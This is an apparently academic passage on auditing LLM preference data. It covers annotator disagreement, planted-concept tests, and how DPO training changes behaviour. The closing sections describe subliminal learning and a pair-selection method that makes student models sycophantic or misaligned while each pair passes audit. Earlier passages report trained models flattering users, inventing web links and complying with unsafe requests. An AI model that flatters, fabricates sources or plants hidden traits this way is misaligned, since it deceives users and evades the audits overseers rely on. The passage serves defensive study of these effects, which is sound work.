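A developer can investigate why coders disagree by asking them to code some responses again a few weeks later. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is noise, and averaging their labels is sensible. If they are consistent with themselves but not with each other, they probably see the concept differently. A clearer codebook may help, but its rules can be too narrow to capture the concept. For example, counting uses of "you should" would produce almost perfect agreement but miss most of what people mean by "preachy".

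When coders disagree, one option is to score each response by the share of coders who see the concept. If three out of four coders find a response preachy, its score is 0.75. Von Recum and colleagues had four people code 500 refusals, and define the quantity to predict as the probability that an annotator would see a refusal. Prediction-powered inference also works with these scores and estimates the average share of coders who see the concept. Nakamura and colleagues instead propose bounds that allow for ambiguous texts. In a simple version, if 11% of responses are clearly preachy and another 7% divide the coders, the developer reports a range of 11% to 18%.

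Averages are no longer enough when the disagreement follows a pattern, for example if religious and secular coders find different responses preachy. A basic model of the differences between coders is

Pr(coder c finds response i preachy) = σ(aᵢ + b_c)

where aᵢ is how preachy the response seems in general and b_c is how readily the coder sees preaching. This assumes that all coders would rank the responses in the same order. If the two groups rank them differently, each group needs its own aᵢ, and the developer should report separate results.

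Modelling the disagreement matters most when the aim is to explain preference judgments, because annotators react to what they themselves see in a response. Suppose an analysis estimates a separate effect of preachiness for each annotator but uses the same preachiness scores for everyone. It can't distinguish an annotator who doesn't mind preaching from one who didn't notice any. The developer can tell the two apart by asking annotators to label some responses for preachiness themselves. These should be responses they haven't voted on, because people who have just rejected an answer may call it preachy to justify their choice.

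## Testing concepts against known answers and trained models

Even when researchers measure a concept accurately, the discovery method may have missed others, and a model trained on the data may not learn the concepts the method found. They can check for missed concepts by planting one in the data and seeing whether the method finds it. They have to train a model on the data to find out what it learns.

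### Planting a concept

In a planted-concept test, a researcher adds a known behaviour, such as ending an answer with a proverb, to one response in a known share of the pairs, then runs the whole discovery method as usual. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar test with artificial features, and Roberts, Stewart and Airoldi ran one with an artificial trend. The methods recovered most of what the researchers had planted. Both groups generated data that suited the method, so real responses would probably be harder.

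Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in a real preference dataset, Dolci, to compare four ways of stopping a model from learning them. The five traits were formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and constantly using the word "goblin". For each trait, they took about 5% of the pairs (13,680) and replaced both responses with new ones written by GPT-4.1 mini, a winning response with the trait and a neutral losing one. Their account of the experiment doesn't mention running the discovery method on the altered data, so it doesn't show whether the method would have found the planted traits.

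These datasets would make a good discovery test because the traits are easy to detect in the model's activations. The researchers used labeled examples of each trait to build simple detectors. On new prompts, these scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. If the discovery method missed one of these traits, it would probably not be because the activations lacked information about it.

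However, this recipe makes a planted concept easier to find than a natural one. One model wrote both responses from the same template, so the trait is almost the only difference between them. An ordinary pair differs in many other ways, and the few active features may capture those differences instead of the trait. A more realistic version would keep the original responses and have a language model add the trait to one of them. The model should also lightly reword the other response, since otherwise the method might find the concept "edited by a language model" instead of the trait.

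The next step is to lower the share of planted pairs until the method starts to miss them. An autoencoder tends to give a concept its own feature only if this reduces the reconstruction error enough, and the reduction is roughly proportional to

f · a²

where f is the share of pairs with the concept and a is how far the concept moves the embedding difference. To be equally worth a feature, a concept in 0.5% of pairs has to move the embedding √(10/0.5), or about 4.5, times as far as one in 10% of pairs. Many of the labeled features that Movva and colleagues report are active in around 10% of pairs. The rarest one on LMArena, at 1%, is for ignoring an instruction to answer with a single word, which makes a very large difference to a response.

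Here are invented results for proverbs in a dataset of 50,000 pairs, with ten runs for each share:

| Share of pairs with a proverb | Runs with a matching feature | Runs in which its label is also right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 9 |
| 2% | 7 | 5 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

The method finds proverbs reliably at 5% and mostly misses them at 1%. The regression on preference judgments has enough data to detect a strong effect even at 0.5%, where 250 pairs contain a proverb. If the proverb always wins, its effect is 100 points with a standard error of about 6. But the regression can't test a concept that has no feature. Ten runs are too few to locate the cut-off precisely, since zero successes in ten is consistent with a true recovery rate of up to about 26%.

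The cut-off will differ for other concepts, so a researcher should plant several kinds, including a word, a format and a tone. At least one should depend on the prompt, such as flattering the user only in answers about physics. The autoencoder in WIMHF, Movva and colleagues' method, doesn't receive the prompt, so it would probably represent this as general flattery or miss it.

### Shuffling the judgments

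Researchers can also swap the winner and loser in a random half of the pairs and count the concepts that the method still reports.

WIMHF uses the judgments only in its last step, so shuffling them tests only its regression. With a Bonferroni correction, about 5 in 100 shuffled runs should yield at least one significant concept. A stricter version reverses either all of an annotator's judgments or none, which keeps them together. If 30 in 100 of these runs yield a significant concept, the usual standard errors are probably too small.

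The test is more revealing for Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses the judgments to propose its principles. If it proposes 50 principles that each apply to 100 pairs, each will be right about half the time, with a standard error of 5 points, and the best will typically reach about 61% by luck. A principle from the real data that is right 60% of the time could therefore easily be luck too, unless it does as well on new pairs.

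### Predicting how training changes a model

Bhalla and colleagues tested their discovery method by training Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on Dolci. They trained it first on the instruction data and then on about 260,000 preference pairs. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to minimise the average of

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

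Here y⁺ is the winning response to prompt x, y⁻ is the losing one, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before DPO. This quantity falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser, regardless of why it won.

The researchers used the differences between winning and losing responses to predict how much DPO would increase or decrease each concept in the model's answers. They then gave prompts from Dolci to the model before and after DPO and measured the actual changes. For concepts across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9). For response concepts paired with a specific kind of prompt, they accounted for 58%.

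The first result is strong evidence that common differences between winners and losers carry over into the trained model. The calculation does not use the labels, so the result is not evidence that they are accurate. A few large changes, such as more formatting or longer answers, could account for much of a high R². Comparing answers of similar length would help rule out length as the explanation. A second model trained on shuffled judgments would show how much the features change when there is no preference to learn.

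The lower figure is harder to interpret because many of the prompt groups contain only about 0.1% of the data. With so few pairs, both the prediction and the measured change are noisy, and noise lowers R² even if the method is right:

expected R² = true R² × reliability of the predictions × reliability of the measured changes

where reliability is the share of the variation that isn't noise. If both reliabilities were 0.76, perfect predictions would produce an R² of 0.58. If both were close to 1, many predictions would have to be wrong. Repeating the calculation on separate halves of the data and of the model's answers would give an estimate of the reliabilities.

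Testing rare concepts also takes many prompts. Suppose training raises the rate of a behaviour from 20% to 40% of answers, but only on 0.1% of prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change, a test needs about 80 relevant answers from each model, which means about 80,000 randomly chosen prompts.

Writing prompts to test for the suspected behaviour takes fewer resources, and Bhalla and colleagues did this for some of their findings. After DPO, the model was more flattering about users' physics theories, wrote more questionable fan fiction, was better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, and added more web links to answers on sensitive subjects. Nearly all of the links were made up. These confirmations are useful, but the researchers chose all four from among their most interesting and egregious results, so they don't show how often the predictions are right. Testing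 a random sample of predictions, including some of no change, would give an estimate of that rate.

The main comparison uses Dolci prompts, which limits what it can show. The model was trained on prompts from this dataset, so it might have learned how to answer these prompts without behaving much differently on others. Dolci prompts not used in training would test for memorisation, and prompts from another source would test whether the behaviour generalises.

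The method predicted that Dolci would teach the model to comply with unsafe requests. DPO did make the model refuse fewer harmful requests on standard safety benchmarks, which are separate from the dataset. It also refused fewer harmless requests, so the model seems to have learned to refuse less in general, not only to comply with unsafe requests.

### Relabeling the votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues tested a concept by changing the data. On LMArena, they took the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, in which users had nearly always voted for an unsafe answer over a refusal. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Because a reward model scores responses rather than writing them, the experiment can't show how a chatbot's behaviour would change.

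With the original votes, the reward model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing scores 25%. A score this far below chance means that the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers and applied this preference to prompts from outside LMArena. After 1,000 swaps, it scored 46.2%. Its accuracy on other subjects, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

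Movva and colleagues don't report a control in which they swapped 1,000 random pairs. The model started below chance (25%), so anything that weakened what it had learned, including random noise, should raise its score towards 25%. Noise could therefore in principle explain up to 16 of the 37 points gained, but not the other 21. In practice, random swaps would probably do much less, since the votes came from two releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 records before cleaning.

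A length-matched control would be more informative, but they don't report one either. Refusals are usually short, so the swaps also taught the model that shorter responses win. If the safe answers in the benchmark are also short, the model could improve without learning anything about safety. To check, a researcher would swap 1,000 pairs in which the losing response was shorter by a similar number of words and neither response refused. If the safety score rose about as much, length would be the better explanation.

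Another useful comparison would be to choose the 1,000 pairs by searching for phrases such as "I can't assist with that". If this worked just as well, the feature would still have helped by drawing attention to refusals, but nobody would need it to select the pairs.

Even with these controls, swapping the responses in a pair reverses every difference between them. Bhalla and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to stop a model from learning one kind of formatting, such as bold text. The model often used fewer emojis and tables as well. To show that refusals alone are responsible, a researcher would need pairs that differ in little else.

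### In the data, in the judgments, in the model

These experiments test different claims: that a concept is present in the data, that it predicts the judgments, and that a model trained on the data learns it. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next.

In about 10% of LMArena pairs, one response offers several options while the other gives a single polished answer, but the estimated effect of this difference on the win rate is zero. Like the discussion of food in Community Alignment, this concept appears in the data but does not predict the judgments.

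Bhalla and colleagues' planted traits show that a concept can predict the judgments without a model learning it. In the 5% of pairs where they planted a trait, the answer with the trait was always preferred, but this wasn't enough for the model to learn it under their normal DPO settings. They also had to rewrite about 5% of the instruction data, or 87,000 answers, to include the trait. More aggressive DPO settings were an alternative, but they damaged the model's other abilities.

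The same preference data can affect two models very differently because preference training changes the probabilities of things a model might already do. Suppose the reward multiplies the odds of a behaviour by 150. A model that initially does it in 1% of answers will then do it in about 60%. A model that initially does it in one answer in a million will do it in only 0.015%, and users will probably never notice.

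Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a concept even if the concept didn't cause the annotators' choices. A model could therefore learn the penalty for sustainability, whatever its cause.

### Traits that no visible concept explains

A model can also learn something that isn't visible in its training data. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they gave a teacher model a trait with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats", then had it write something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. They trained a student model on that output. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

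A concept discovery method run on those numbers might find "long sequences" or "repeated digits", with accurate labels and perfect stability, and still not reveal the preference for cats.

It is unclear how common this is in practice. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in a much smaller open model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's weights have less reason to worry about number sequences.

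Preference judgments can also pass traits from one model to another. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) used a judge model that favored a particular animal. Training another model on the judge's choices increased that model's preference for the animal, and training on the reversed choices reduced it. The reversal is a good control because it keeps the responses the same and changes only the judgments. The effect was weak in the 7-billion-parameter model tested, though a second round of training sometimes strengthened it.

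The most worrying result for developers involves pairs from a real dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a selection method from Aden-Ali and colleagues, which gives each pair the weight

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

where p is a teacher model's probability for a response and s is an instruction to show some trait, such as flattering users. The weight measures how much the instruction strengthens the teacher's preference for the winner. If the winner is twice as likely as the loser without the instruction and eight times as likely with it, the weight is log 8 − log 2, or about 1.4.

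The researchers used these weights to select 25,000 pairs from about 740,000 in Tulu 2.5, a preference dataset. DPO on the selected pairs made every student model they tried more sycophantic, or more misaligned when they selected for misalignment instead. Random pairs from the same dataset had less effect. Unlike the original number sequences, the selected pairs also changed students' behavior when the student and teacher were different models.

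This demonstration is less clean than the numbers, because an ordinary audit might find flattery in some of these pairs. But no one had to write a new response or change a judgment. A developer could check each pair separately, find nothing wrong, and still train a sycophantic model.

Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the questionable fan fiction persisted after their filtering because the model had already learned it from the instruction data, and related preference pairs then reinforced it. An audit of the preference data alone would have missed this.

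An audit of visible concepts can therefore find problems in a dataset but can't certify that it has none. A different kind of search may catch some of the problems it misses. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents SALVE, a method that looks for an instruction that minimises the DPO loss on the data when the model follows it. The wording of that instruction describes what the data would teach. In a planted-concept test, the researchers ran SALVE three times per student model on the selected pairs and three times on random ones as a control, and SALVE detected the planted traits. Because SALVE depends on how a model responds to the data, it can find a trait that no reader would notice, but only if some instruction can produce that trait.
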